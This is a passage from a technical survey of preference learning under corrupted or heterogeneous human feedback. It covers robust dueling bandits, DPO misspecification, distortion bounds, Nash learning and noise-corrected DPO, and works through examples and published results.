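A strong adversary can wait until the learner has chosen two options to compare, then falsify only that result. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, studied this case for problems with too many options to list. Each round has a context, such as a user's question, and d known features describe each option in that context. The reward of an option is a weighted sum of its features, with unknown weights θ, and the chance of preferring one option to another is an increasing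 function σ of their difference in reward. C is the number of flipped answers, and regret adds up how far the reward of each chosen option falls below that of the best one.

They proved that no algorithm can avoid losing reward of order dC to corruption. In their hard case, one of d options is slightly better than the rest. Whenever the learner includes the good option in a comparison, the adversary replaces the result with a coin toss, until it has done so C times. With ten options and C = 1,000, the learner fills 5,000 places in 2,500 rounds, so at most five options can have appeared 1,000 times. If the good option is one of the others, every result the learner has seen was a coin toss, and it has lost reward in nearly every round.

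### Why rare comparisons are the dangerous ones

Suppose routes differ in length and noise, and the trainer has answered 990 comparisons between routes that differ only in length. Flipping one of these answers hardly changes the robot's estimate of how much the trainer cares about length. But if the trainer has never compared routes that differ in noise, the first such answer determines which way the robot's estimate for noise moves, and flipping that answer moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

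Di and colleagues' algorithm, robust contextual dueling bandits (RCDB), keeps track of what it has already tested. Write φ<sub>i</sub> for the difference between the features of the two options in round i, w<sub>i</sub> for the weight of that comparison, and κ for the smallest slope of σ. The matrix

$$\Sigma_t = \lambda I + \kappa \sum_{i<t} w_i\,\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}$$

records how much evidence the learner has in each direction, with a small constant λ to start from. The uncertainty of a new comparison is

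$$u_t = \sqrt{\phi_t^{\top}\,\Sigma_t^{-1}\,\phi_t}$$

With λ = 1, κ = 0.1 and feature differences of length 1, it is 1 for the first noisy comparison and 1/√(1 + 0.1 × 990) = 0.1 for another comparison of length 1.

In each round the algorithm does the following:

1. It estimates θ by maximum likelihood, counting each past comparison according to its weight.
2. For every possible pair, it adds up the estimated rewards of the two options and a bonus of β times the pair's uncertainty, and shows the trainer the pair with the highest total.
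3. It observes the answer, which the adversary may have flipped.
4. It gives the new comparison the weight w = min(1, α/u), where α is a fixed cap.

The bonus keeps the learner interested in pairs it knows little about, and the weight prevents a single answer about such a pair from counting too much. To see how the cap works, let o<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the observed answer favours the first option and 0 otherwise. The estimate of θ solves

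$$\lambda\theta + \sum_i w_i\bigl(\sigma(\phi_i^{\top}\theta) - o_i\bigr)\phi_i = 0$$

A flip changes o<sub>i</sub> by 1, which changes the sum by w<sub>i</sub>φ<sub>i</sub>. On the scale that defines uncertainty, this change has size w<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub>, which is at most α. All C flips together therefore contribute at most αC, whichever comparisons the adversary flips.

Di and colleagues set α to √d/(C√κ), which is 0.22 with two features and C = 20. The first comparison of noise then has a weight of 0.22, while comparisons of length keep their full weight. Twenty flips can contribute at most 4.5, compared with 20 without weights. The learner already has to allow for an error of about 4.5 because honest answers are random.

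The weight depends only on the pair and ignores the answer, so the algorithm never finds out which answers are false. It discounts honest answers about noise just as much. In this example it needs roughly 310 comparisons of noise before new ones get full weight, and these carry as much information as 190 comparisons at full weight would. This is where the corruption term in the regret comes from. Up to logarithms, the regret is at most of order

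$$\frac{d\sqrt{T}}{\kappa} + \frac{dC}{\kappa}$$

and Di and colleagues show that for some choice of σ no algorithm can improve on this order.

### One answer in a thousand

The loss from learning equals the loss from corruption when C = √T. In a million rounds, ignoring constants, this happens at 1,000 flipped answers, or 0.1% of the total. At 1%, the loss from corruption is ten times the loss from learning. In a longer run, the two are equal at a larger number of flips but a smaller share of the total. In 100 million rounds, this happens at 10,000 flips, or 0.01%.

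For the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model, the threshold can be lower still, because the curve flattens out when one option is much better than the other. If the weights θ have length at most B, κ can be as small as 0.105 for B = 1 and 0.0025 for B = 3. A second algorithm by Di and colleagues removes κ from the main learning term, because the learner comes to compare mostly good options, whose rewards are close, and the slope for such pairs is near its maximum of 1/4. The corruption term keeps its factor of 1/κ because a strong adversary can save its flips for pairs in which one option is much better. The two terms are then of order dB<sup>1.5</sup>√T and dBC/κ. With B = 1 and a million rounds, they are equal at about 105 flips. Both terms are upper bounds, so the flips may do less harm than the bounds allow.

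### When only the worst outcomes count

Some applications care less about the average result than about rare disasters. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, measure a policy by its conditional value-at-risk, which is its average reward over the worst share q of its runs. In each episode, the trainer compares the learner's run with a fixed reference run, and a strong adversary may flip up to C of these answers. Using the same weights as Di and colleagues, they prove that over T episodes in a known environment the leading terms of the regret are of order

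$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{T}{q}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa q}$$

For the worst 20% of runs, the learning term is 2.2 times as large as in the ordinary case, and the corruption term is five times as large. The threshold in a million episodes therefore falls from 1,000 flips to about 450. If false answers make the robot overrate each run in the worst fifth by 0.1, and no others, its estimate of the overall average is wrong by only 0.02, but its estimate of the average over the worst fifth is wrong by 0.1.

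They tested the method on a small simulated task with nine possible policies, four final outcomes and 6,000 episodes. Four simulated adversaries could each flip 20 answers. One flipped answers at random, and the others used strategies the paper calls greedy, truth-aware and misleading-target. The comparison method allowed for 20 flips but gave every answer full weight. The table shows the range of average regret across the four adversaries, with ten trials each.

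| Method | Environment known | Environment learned from experience |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted answers | 2,603 to 2,700 | 3,559 to 3,630 |
| Unweighted answers | 5,367 to 5,505 | 5,943 to 6,026 |

Weighting roughly halved the regret when the environment was known. The adversary's strategy made almost no difference, which suggests that most of the regret came from the extra exploration needed to guard against corruption and little from the flipped answers. A third method, which assumed that every answer was honest, could do better than both over 6,000 episodes because it explored less.

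### When the assumed budget is too small

The third method had no valid guarantee, though. Like RCDB, it maintains a confidence region, a set of weights θ that should contain the true ones with high probability. When the environment was known, the true weights fell outside this region in two of ten trials with 60 flips and in all ten with 80 flips (1.3% of the episodes). The learner cannot detect this because it has no access to the true weights.

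RCDB has the same weakness, because both α and β depend on C. If C is unknown, someone has to choose a tolerance C̄. The bound holds with C̄ in place of C as long as the actual number of flips is at most C̄. If there are more flips than that, the learner may still do well, but the only guarantee is that regret grows at most in proportion to T, which is true of any algorithm here.

Setting C̄ = √T, which is a tolerance of 1,000 flips in a million rounds, does not change the order of the regret. A tolerance of 50,000 adds about 50 times as much regret as learning does, even if nobody tampers with the feedback. Against a strong adversary, some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Di and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by He and colleagues that an algorithm that is near-optimal when there is no corruption cannot also keep regret below order T once corruption reaches order √T. Against weak adversaries,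 a general method can convert algorithms that need C as an input into ones that do not.

### Errors that fade

A strong adversary is a pessimistic model of an ordinary user. People often learn what they like as they use a system, so their errors may shrink. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* whether such shrinking errors make learning easier. In their model, a user misjudges the difference in utility between two options by at most about t<sup>ρ−1</sup> in round t, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. Errors fade faster when ρ is smaller, and at ρ = 1 they need not fade. The total error over T rounds is at most of order T<sup>ρ</sup>, and this total corresponds to C.

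Their answer is discouraging. Even if the learner knows ρ, its regret can be at least of order

$$d\,\max\bigl(\sqrt{T},\;T^{\rho}\bigr)$$

With ρ = 0.75, the permitted error is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.03 after a million. An error of 0.03 changes the probability of a choice by less than one percentage point under the logistic curve. Yet after a million rounds, T<sup>ρ</sup> is about 31,600, while √T is 1,000.

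A simplified example shows how such small errors can do lasting harm. Suppose the robot can change its speed by an amount a between −0.178 and 0.178, and the user's utility is θa − a²/2, where θ is 0.178 for a user who likes speed and −0.178 for one who likes caution. The term θa is never larger than 0.178², or about 0.032, and the permitted error is at least that large in each of the million rounds. Errors can therefore cancel this term, so that both users give the same feedback. Whatever speeds the robot chooses, it loses an average of at least 0.016 per round with one of them, or about 15,800 in total.

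In this example the learner observes utilities directly, with some noise. Cheng and colleagues also start from this easier problem, then convert the result to comparisons. The example works only if the options lie close together. If the robot could also try extreme speeds, the two users would feel so differently about them that the small errors of later rounds could not hide the difference.

Cheng and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when it knows ρ. It uses comparisons to estimate which direction improves its current option, and moves the option that way step by step. Its regret is at most the sum of a decision error, the loss from the options it chooses while learning, and a feedback error, which arises when corrupted comparisons distort the estimated direction. The same analysis gives bounds for older step-by-step methods when errors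 do not fade, but these are looser than the lower bound.

Fading errors therefore seem to harm learning as much as arbitrary corruption of the same total size. Cheng and colleagues call this only a hint. They study curved utilities and errors that shift probabilities, while the earlier lower bounds concern other kinds of options and adversaries who reverse whole answers. It is still unknown whether arbitrary corruption is harder to handle than fading errors in their setting.

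### More labellers, same mistake

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) considers feedback from M sources, which can be people, reward models or rules of thumb. In each episode, every source compares the learner's run with a run of a reference policy. For each source, the differences between its probability of preferring the learner's run and an ideal judge's probability add up to at most ω over T episodes. If a source has a 75% chance of preferring the learner's run in an episode and an ideal judge has an 80% chance, that episode adds 0.05 to the source's total.

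Their algorithm has regret of order √(T/M) + ω, up to logarithms, and no algorithm can do better than the larger of the two terms. Over a million episodes, going from one source to 100 reduces the first term from 1,000 to 100. The second term doesn't change, because all sources may share the same mistake. Extra sources therefore stop helping once ω exceeds √(T/M). With 100 sources, this happens at an average shift in probability of only 0.0001 per episode.

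Shi and colleagues also examined a learner that pools all the answers and treats them as ideal. They constructed a case in which its regret is at least of order ω√T or T, whichever is smaller. With 100 sources, a million episodes and ω = 100, this is 100,000, compared with about 200 for the algorithm that allows for errors, ignoring constants and logarithms. At ω = 1,000, the pooled learner can lose a fixed share of the available reward indefinitely. The proof adapts a known weakness of unweighted methods for ordinary bandits. The constructed case is a worst case, so it does not show that pooling usually fails. In Ni and Lai's small simulation, ignoring corruption did little harm for a while.

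### Does a budget describe human error?

The assumption that only a limited number of answers are corrupted fits some problems well. A few fake accounts on a shopping site, or a bug that reverses the buttons for an afternoon, can corrupt a limited number of answers. The corruption may not be random, so a theorem that covers the worst placement of the corrupted answers is useful.

A corruption budget greatly overstates the regret caused by ordinary carelessness. Suppose the trainer of the robot with three routes presses the wrong button at random in 20% of comparisons. In a million rounds that is 200,000 false answers, so the 2C term alone adds 400,000 to the regret bound, as much as the robot would lose by always comparing the worst route with itself. But random flips don't change the ranking of the routes. They only shrink each gap, here to 60% of its size. This is equivalent to an honest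 trainer with weaker preferences, so the bound with C = 0 applies to the smaller gaps. Converted back to the true gaps, it gives a regret bound of about 2,500.

Saha and Gaillard's simulations with ten options are consistent with this. They flipped 20% or 40% of the answers at random, and the budget bound gives no guarantee at those rates. Every algorithm they tested did clearly worse than with unflipped answers, but their own still performed best and tended to settle on the winner fastest.

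Systematic bias, such as a preference for the corridor with the better camera view, also uses up the budget at a steady rate. Here the pessimism is justified, because a bias strong enough to change the ranking does cause the robot a permanent loss.

In their work on several sources, Shi and colleagues treat differences in taste the same way, such as disagreements between annotators about how long an answer should be or how to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. If an annotator's preference for long answers shifts the probabilities by an average of 0.05, it uses up a budget of 50,000 in a million episodes, and the guarantee for that budget is 500 times weaker than the one for 100 ideal sources. The calculation also assumes that one ideal judge exists, which is doubtful in matters of taste.

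## What is learned from comparisons when no single score explains people's choices?

When people's tastes differ, there may be no single set of scores that explains everyone's choices. RLHF and DPO nevertheless give each answer one score. The resulting errors differ from those caused by a careless or hostile trainer because they can occur even when everyone labels honestly, and collecting more labels does not help.

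### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose a third of a chatbot's users rank three answers in the order A, B, C, a third in the order B, C, A, and a third in the order C, A, B. Each user is consistent, but two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, point out that a population can have cyclic preferences even if no individual does. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found cycles in real human preferences.

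No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The Bradley–Terry model settles on a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data. If all pairs appear equally often, the three scores are equal. If A and B meet ten times as often as the other pairs, the best-fitting scores are about 0.29 for A, 0 for C and −0.29 for B. (These figures are plain arithmetic from the Bradley–Terry formula, not a published result.)

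A now ranks first because it wins 7 of every 11 comparisons it takes part in, while C wins half of its comparisons and B wins 4 of every 11. The model predicts that A beats C 57% of the time, but A actually loses to C 67% of the time. B would rank first if B and C were compared most often, and C would rank first if C and A were. Whoever chooses the pairs can therefore determine which option ranks first without falsifying any answers.

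### Strong and weak preferences in one pool

Two answers cannot form a cycle, but pooling can still give the wrong result. Suppose 70% of users have a score gap of 1 in favour of A, and 30% have a gap of 4 in favour of B. On average, B leads by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. The share of comparisons that A wins is

$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-4) \approx 0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.018 \approx 0.517$$

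where σ is the logistic curve. The fitted score therefore puts A ahead, by about 0.07, and further comparisons only confirm it. (This, too, is arithmetic rather than a published finding.)

The curve is nearly flat for large gaps, so a gap of 4 moves the probability of a choice only about twice as far from one half as a gap of 1 does. The 30% who care a lot about the answer therefore have far less influence than they would if the gaps were averaged.

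*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when RLHF pools people with different preferences, it in effect ranks answers by their Borda scores, which measure how often each answer is preferred to the alternatives. The results can be very different from those of maximising expected utility. The paper's method estimates a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so a wide spread can reveal that something missing from the data, such as who the labeller was, affects the choices. In chatbot experiments, the method detected such hidden influences and made the models much less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. People still have to decide how much weight to give a minority's preferences.

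### When the policy cannot express the reward

DPO can fail even if one score explains every choice, because it takes the score of each answer y from the policy itself:

$$\hat r(y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference policy and λ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to it. A language model has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are possible answers, so it can express only some combinations of scores.

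Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, showed that when the true reward is not among the expressible scores, DPO finds the ones whose predicted choices are closest to the real choices in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. As in the cycle, no available scores fit every pair, so pairs compared more often have more influence on the result.

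Their counterexample has three possible answers, with true rewards of 1 (poor), 2 (good) and 3 (best). The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e<sup>θ</sup> for the good answer, e<sup>−θ</sup> for the best and 1 for the poor one. θ starts at 0, so all three are equally likely. If nearly all comparisons are between the good answer and the poor one, DPO learns that the good one is better and raises θ, which also makes the best answer less likely.

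With λ = 1, θ goes to 1. The good answer's probability rises to 0.67, the best answer's falls to 0.09, and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.85. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model would have lowered θ, since the reward gained from the best answer outweighs the reward lost from the good one. DPO would also lower θ if all pairs appeared equally often, but it raises θ once the good and poor answers are compared more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. This happens even though the trainer follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the data are unlimited.

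Gopalan and colleagues' fix, AuxDPO, adds an extra adjustable number to the score of each answer in the data. It restricts these numbers to changes in reward that would not affect the policy RLHF chooses, as long as the policy stays close to the reference. In the example, the changes must be equal for the good and best answers, but the change for the poor answer can be anything. The rewards of 2 (good), 3 (best) and 1 (poor) then split into two parts. The extra numbers account for 2.5, 2.5 and 1, and the policy can represent the remaining −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which favour the best answer however often each pair is compared.

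In practice, AuxDPO enforces the restriction only approximately, through a penalty. The researchers tested it on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, which at first answered 25% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects.

| Training data | DPO | AuxDPO | Best of two other DPO variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| General preference data | 27.1% | 39.3% | 32.6% |
| Questions from the test's own subjects | 46.6% | 52.0% | 48.3% |

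These gains are large, especially with general data, but they do not show that AuxDPO works for the reason the theory gives, because the true reward behind the training data is unknown.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, locate the problem in the reference policy instead. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the policy that is optimal for RLHF satisfies

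$$\log\frac{\pi^*(w)}{\pi^*(l)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)} + \frac{r(w)-r(l)}{\lambda}$$

Suppose the reference policy gives the rejected answer 20 times as often as the preferred one, so the first term on the right is −3. With a reward gap of 1 and λ = 0.5, the second term adds 2. The total is −1, so the optimal policy still gives the rejected answer 2.7 times as often. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if the total is positive for every pair in the data.

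That conclusion seems too strong. With unlimited Bradley–Terry data and a policy class that can express the true reward, DPO's loss is lowest at the same policy whether the total is positive or negative, as Gopalan and colleagues also find. Both methods therefore share an optimum, and the condition determines when that optimum conflicts with people's preferences. The methods do differ when the data contain only one label per pair, because DPO can then keep lowering its loss by widening the gap without limit.

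Yang and colleagues also point out that DPO training may stop while the policy still favours the rejected answer. The loss falls as soon as the policy favours that answer less than the reference policy did, and the training signal weakens as the policy improves. Their method, constrained preference optimisation, adds a constraint that pushes the policy to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one. This helps only if the recorded preference should override the reference policy.

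### How much average utility pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average utility can be lost by pooling comparisons from different users. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and that each user's comparisons follow a Bradley–Terry model with rationality constant β. The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility they could have had.

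If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. Gölz and colleagues suggest β ≈ 4.6, at which users choose their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time. The bound is then about 2.34.

The proof uses an example in which one valuable answer is hidden among many others. With β = 4.6, suppose 18.7% of users value this special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Every pair of answers then splits the population 50 to 50, so the comparisons can't show which answer is special. Yet its average utility is 0.187, about 2.3 times the 0.081 average of each other answer. As the 0.1 shrinks towards zero and the group sizes are adjusted to keep the splits even, the ratio approaches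 2.34.

Several comparisons from the same user could in principle reveal who has strong preferences. Even with such data, the lower bound holds for any method that gives little probability to an answer that loses to every other answer. Both RLHF and the main alternative here, Nash learning, which searches for a policy that no other policy beats, do this. The table gives the bounds for large β.

| Method | Any policy permitted | Policy must stay near a reference |
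|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or have no limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

DPO shares RLHF's bounds because Gölz and colleagues let the policy take any probabilities, which rules out the problem with small policy classes.

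The exponential loss arises when the reference policy rules out the answer that most comparisons involve. Suppose a chatbot can reply with a full answer, a short answer or a joke, and β = 4.6. 96.5% of users value the full answer at 1, the short answer at 0.22 and the joke at 0. The other 3.5% value the joke at 1 and the other two replies at 0. Almost every comparison involves the full answer. The joke beats the full answer in 4.4% of their comparisons, and the short answer beats it in 4.3% of theirs, so the joke gets a higher score than the short answer.

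This does no harm if the chatbot can learn to give the full answer. But if its reference policy almost never gives it, and training has to stay close to that policy, RLHF chooses the joke over the short answer. Average utility is then 0.035 instead of 0.21, which is lower by a factor of six. For a similar population at β = 10, it is lower by a factor of about 500. In direct comparisons between the two, 71% of choices would favour the short answer, but there are too few of these comparisons to affect the scores.

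Gölz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare the answers of two anonymous language models. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to these choices, so the top-ranked model could in theory have a much lower average utility than another. The scores also depend on which models are compared with each other, so they are concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often. However, all these bounds are worst cases, and they do not measure the distortion of any real leaderboard or chatbot.

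### A policy that no rival beats

Dudík and colleagues proposed the von Neumann winner as a target, which exists even when preferences form a cycle. It is a policy, possibly randomised, that on average wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. In the cycle of A, B and C, it picks each answer a third of the time.

There is always a randomised policy that has at least an even chance of being preferred to any other policy. This can be shown with a game in which two players each choose a policy, and the player whose answer the trainer prefers wins. The rules are the same for both players, so neither has an advantage when both play as well as possible. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player can therefore choose a randomised policy that guarantees at least an even chance of winning, whatever the opponent does.

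For the three routes the trainer compared earlier, the von Neumann winner sends the delivery robot through the mail room two thirds of the time and through each corridor one sixth of the time. The short corridor was the Borda winner, but a robot that always took it would lose 60% of its comparisons with one that took the mail room. Dudík and colleagues add that duplicating options can change the Borda winner, but a von Neumann winner remains unbeaten no matter how many copies the learner adds.

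Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They first train a preference model that takes two answers and predicts which one people will choose. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, these predictions, unlike Bradley–Terry scores, do not depend on how often each pair appeared in the data. They then look for the policy that no other policy beats, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

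Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two steps:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy to form an opponent.
2. Starting from the opponent's probabilities, increase the probability of each answer according to how often it beats the opponent.

If λ is the strength of the penalty, the KL divergence from the solution is at most 8/(λ²(T + 1)) after T rounds. With λ = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 rounds. The proof assumes that the algorithm is given the exact preferences and stores a separate probability for every answer, which no language model does.

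In text summarisation, the best Nash-MD model beat an RLHF model in 60% of comparisons judged by the language model PaLM 2 Large. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison is not fair, because the two methods used different learned models of preference.

A von Neumann winner is guaranteed to be unbeaten even if people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, but only as judged by the feedback. If people favour assertive answers over accurate ones, the winner will be assertive. The guarantee also assumes that the trainer's choice does not depend on which answer comes first, and that training and later use draw on the same population.

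To say anything about utility, Gölz and colleagues have to bring back the Bradley–Terry model for each individual user. Their proof then takes one step. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the policy of highest average utility. On the logistic curve, an answer's lead in utility raises its chance of winning by at most β/4 times the lead, and a deficit lowers it by at least ℓβ times the deficit, where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β. Averaging over users gives

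$$0 \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac14\,U_{\text{Nash}} - \ell\,U_{\text{best}}\right)$$

so the best average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times that of the Nash policy, which is the lower bound again.

Nash learning does not solve the problem of the 70% who prefer A and the 30% who prefer B. A wins 51.7% of comparisons, so Nash learning always picks A when there is no reference policy to constrain it. The score gaps are the same as before if β is 4, the 70% value A at 0.25 and B at 0, and the 30% value A at 0 and B at 1. B's average utility is then 0.30 and A's is 0.175, a ratio of 1.7, which is within the guaranteed limit of 2.07.

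A policy that performs well on average can still serve one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to overlapping groups, such as users with certain account settings. Its method trains one policy that can respond differently to different groups, so that no fixed policy beats it by much within any group. The worst-case factor stays the same, because group membership may reveal nothing about taste, but it approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite answer. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons, distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The method needs more comparisons for smaller groups, and someone has to choose the groups in advance.

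### When the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) offer a reasonable defence of Bradley–Terry models in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They argue that a reward model used to pick the best of several answers only has to rank them correctly. If the true rewards are 1, 2 and 3, estimates of 1, 4 and 9 lead to the same choice. They also argue that Bradley–Terry models preserve the order, and that ordinary classifiers trained to tell preferred answers from rejected ones can too.

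The exact shape of the curve often matters little to the ranking. If labellers' errors followed a normal distribution, for example, a higher value would still mean a better chance of winning. Similarly, a wrong β was often harmless when a learner inferred rewards from behaviour.

The defence assumes, as Sun and colleagues state, that each answer has one true value. A cycle has no correct order to preserve. In the case of the 70% and the 30%, the model preserves the majority's order, which is the reverse of the order by average utility. The correct order is also not always enough for RLHF, because RLHF weighs rewards against a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Estimates of 1, 4 and 9 would move the policy much further from the reference than the true rewards of 1, 2 and 3.

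## How many wrong labels can preference training bear?

Some labels will favour the worse answer even when each answer has one true value, as Sun and colleagues' defence of Bradley–Terry models requires. The number of wrong labels a learner can tolerate depends mostly on where they fall. DPO can learn from a dataset in which 40% of labels are reversed at random, but 1% can be too many if someone chooses which labels to reverse. In both cases the learner trains on a fixed dataset, so it cannot collect more comparisons where its estimates are uncertain, as a dueling bandit facing a corruption budget can.

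### Disagreement is not an error rate

In the language-model projects that Kaufmann and colleagues surveyed, people doing the same labelling task agreed with each other about 73% of the time. We can convert this figure into a flip rate if we assume that each comparison has one right answer and that each labeller independently misses it with probability ε. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Agreement of 73% would then imply that ε is about 16%.

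But labellers who behave exactly as the algorithm assumes could also produce the same 73% agreement. If two answers differ in score by 1.65, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that each labeller prefers the better one 84% of the time, so two such labellers agree 73% of the time. RLHF and DPO already allow for this variation. Labellers who share a bias can also agree on wrong labels, so an agreement figure alone is compatible with almost any flip rate.

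### Undoing random flips

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same probability, below 1/2, of being flipped at random. The learner doesn't know which labels were flipped, so it cannot compute DPO's loss on the original labels directly. But it can take a weighted sum of the loss on the recorded label and the loss on the opposite label, with weights chosen so that the sum equals, on average, the loss on the original label.

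With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is the original one, and the sum is aL + bL′. Otherwise it is aL′ + bL. The average equals L if

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\, b = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\, a + (1-\varepsilon)\, b = 0$$

Solving these equations gives the corrected loss:

$$\hat L = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{recorded label}) \;-\; \varepsilon\,L(\text{reversed label})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

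Suppose ε is 0.1, L is 0.20 and L′ is 1.70. The corrected loss is 0.01 if the label is intact and 1.89 if it has flipped. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, these average 0.20, the same as the loss on the original label.

The average is right, but individual values vary more, so the learner needs more data. For policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of d features (up to a normalising constant), Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the weights after n comparisons is at most of order

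$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The factor 1 − 2ε is the share of the signal that remains after the flips. If 90% of people prefer an answer and 40% of labels flip, only 58% of the recorded labels favour that answer, so its lead over an even split shrinks from 40 percentage points to 8. The signal is then one-fifth as strong, and the learner needs 25 times as many comparisons to compensate.

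| Flip rate ε | Factor in the error bound | Comparisons needed for the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.6 times as many |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.8 times as many |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 6.25 times as many |
| 0.4 | 5 | 25 times as many |
| 0.45 | 10 | 100 times as many |

The proof also bounds the lost reward, but only if the dataset has good coverage, meaning that its answers vary in every feature. If all the answers are equally long, no number of comparisons will reveal how much people care about length. For neural networks in general, the error bound has an extra term that does not shrink as the dataset grows.

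The corrected loss also has a weakness that follows from its formula. If z is the model's log-odds in favour of the recorded label, the loss on the reversed label is always exactly z higher than the loss on the recorded one. The corrected loss is therefore

$$\hat L = -\log\sigma(z) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,z$$

and it keeps falling as z grows. A flexible model that sees each comparison only once labelled can push z towards infinity on every one of them, including the flipped ones. The theorem avoids this by limiting the size of the weights. In practice, someone has to stop training early or limit the model in another way.

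### What 40% random flips did to a language model

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, using the task of completing film reviews so that they sounded positive. A separate sentiment classifier provided the true reward. From pairs of reviews with clearly different rewards, they took 10,000 for training and reversed 40% of the labels at random. The table gives the mean reward after training. Conservative loss, an older remedy, adds the reversed-label loss with weight ε, whereas the corrected loss subtracts it.

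| Labels and loss | DPO | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No flips, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flips, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flips, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flips, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Ordinary DPO lost only about a tenth of the reward, which fits the earlier observation that uniform random flips shrink preferences without changing their order. The conservative loss shrinks the preferences a second time. If 90% of people prefer an answer and 20% of labels flip, 74% of the recorded labels favour it, and a model that fits the conservative loss exactly would predict 64%. This extra shrinkage may explain why the conservative loss did worse than ordinary DPO, although it helped when the researchers trained a separate reward model.

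The test conditions favoured the correction. The researchers knew the flip rate because they had flipped the labels themselves, and training made only about one and a half passes through the data, which left the model little time to memorise false labels. Other tasks may also be more sensitive to wrong labels. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in flipped labels can lower a model's win rate by 30%. A win rate is how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a rival's, so a slight decline in quality can change it a lot if the two are closely matched.

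### If the assumed flip rate is wrong

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' theorem requires the true ε. The effect of using another value ε̂ follows from the loss. With unlimited data and a policy that can fit any preference, the learner's estimate satisfies

$$\text{estimated preference} - \tfrac12 \;=\; \frac{1-2\varepsilon}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}\,\bigl(\text{true preference} - \tfrac12\bigr)$$

as long as the result is below 1. Suppose again that 90% of people prefer an answer and the true flip rate is 0.2. A learner that assumes no flips estimates 74%, and one that assumes 0.1 estimates 80%. These errors are mild, since the order of the answers stays right and the policy only moves less far from its reference. A learner that assumes 0.25 estimates 98%. At 0.3 the formula gives 110%, which no model can match, so the score gap grows without limit. Overestimating the flip rate is therefore riskier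 than underestimating it.

This could easily happen with the agreement figures. Someone might take 73% agreement to mean that 16% of labels were flipped, when the labellers were following the Bradley–Terry curve and preferring the better answer 84% of the time. The correction would then raise the estimated preference for the better answer from 84% to 100%.

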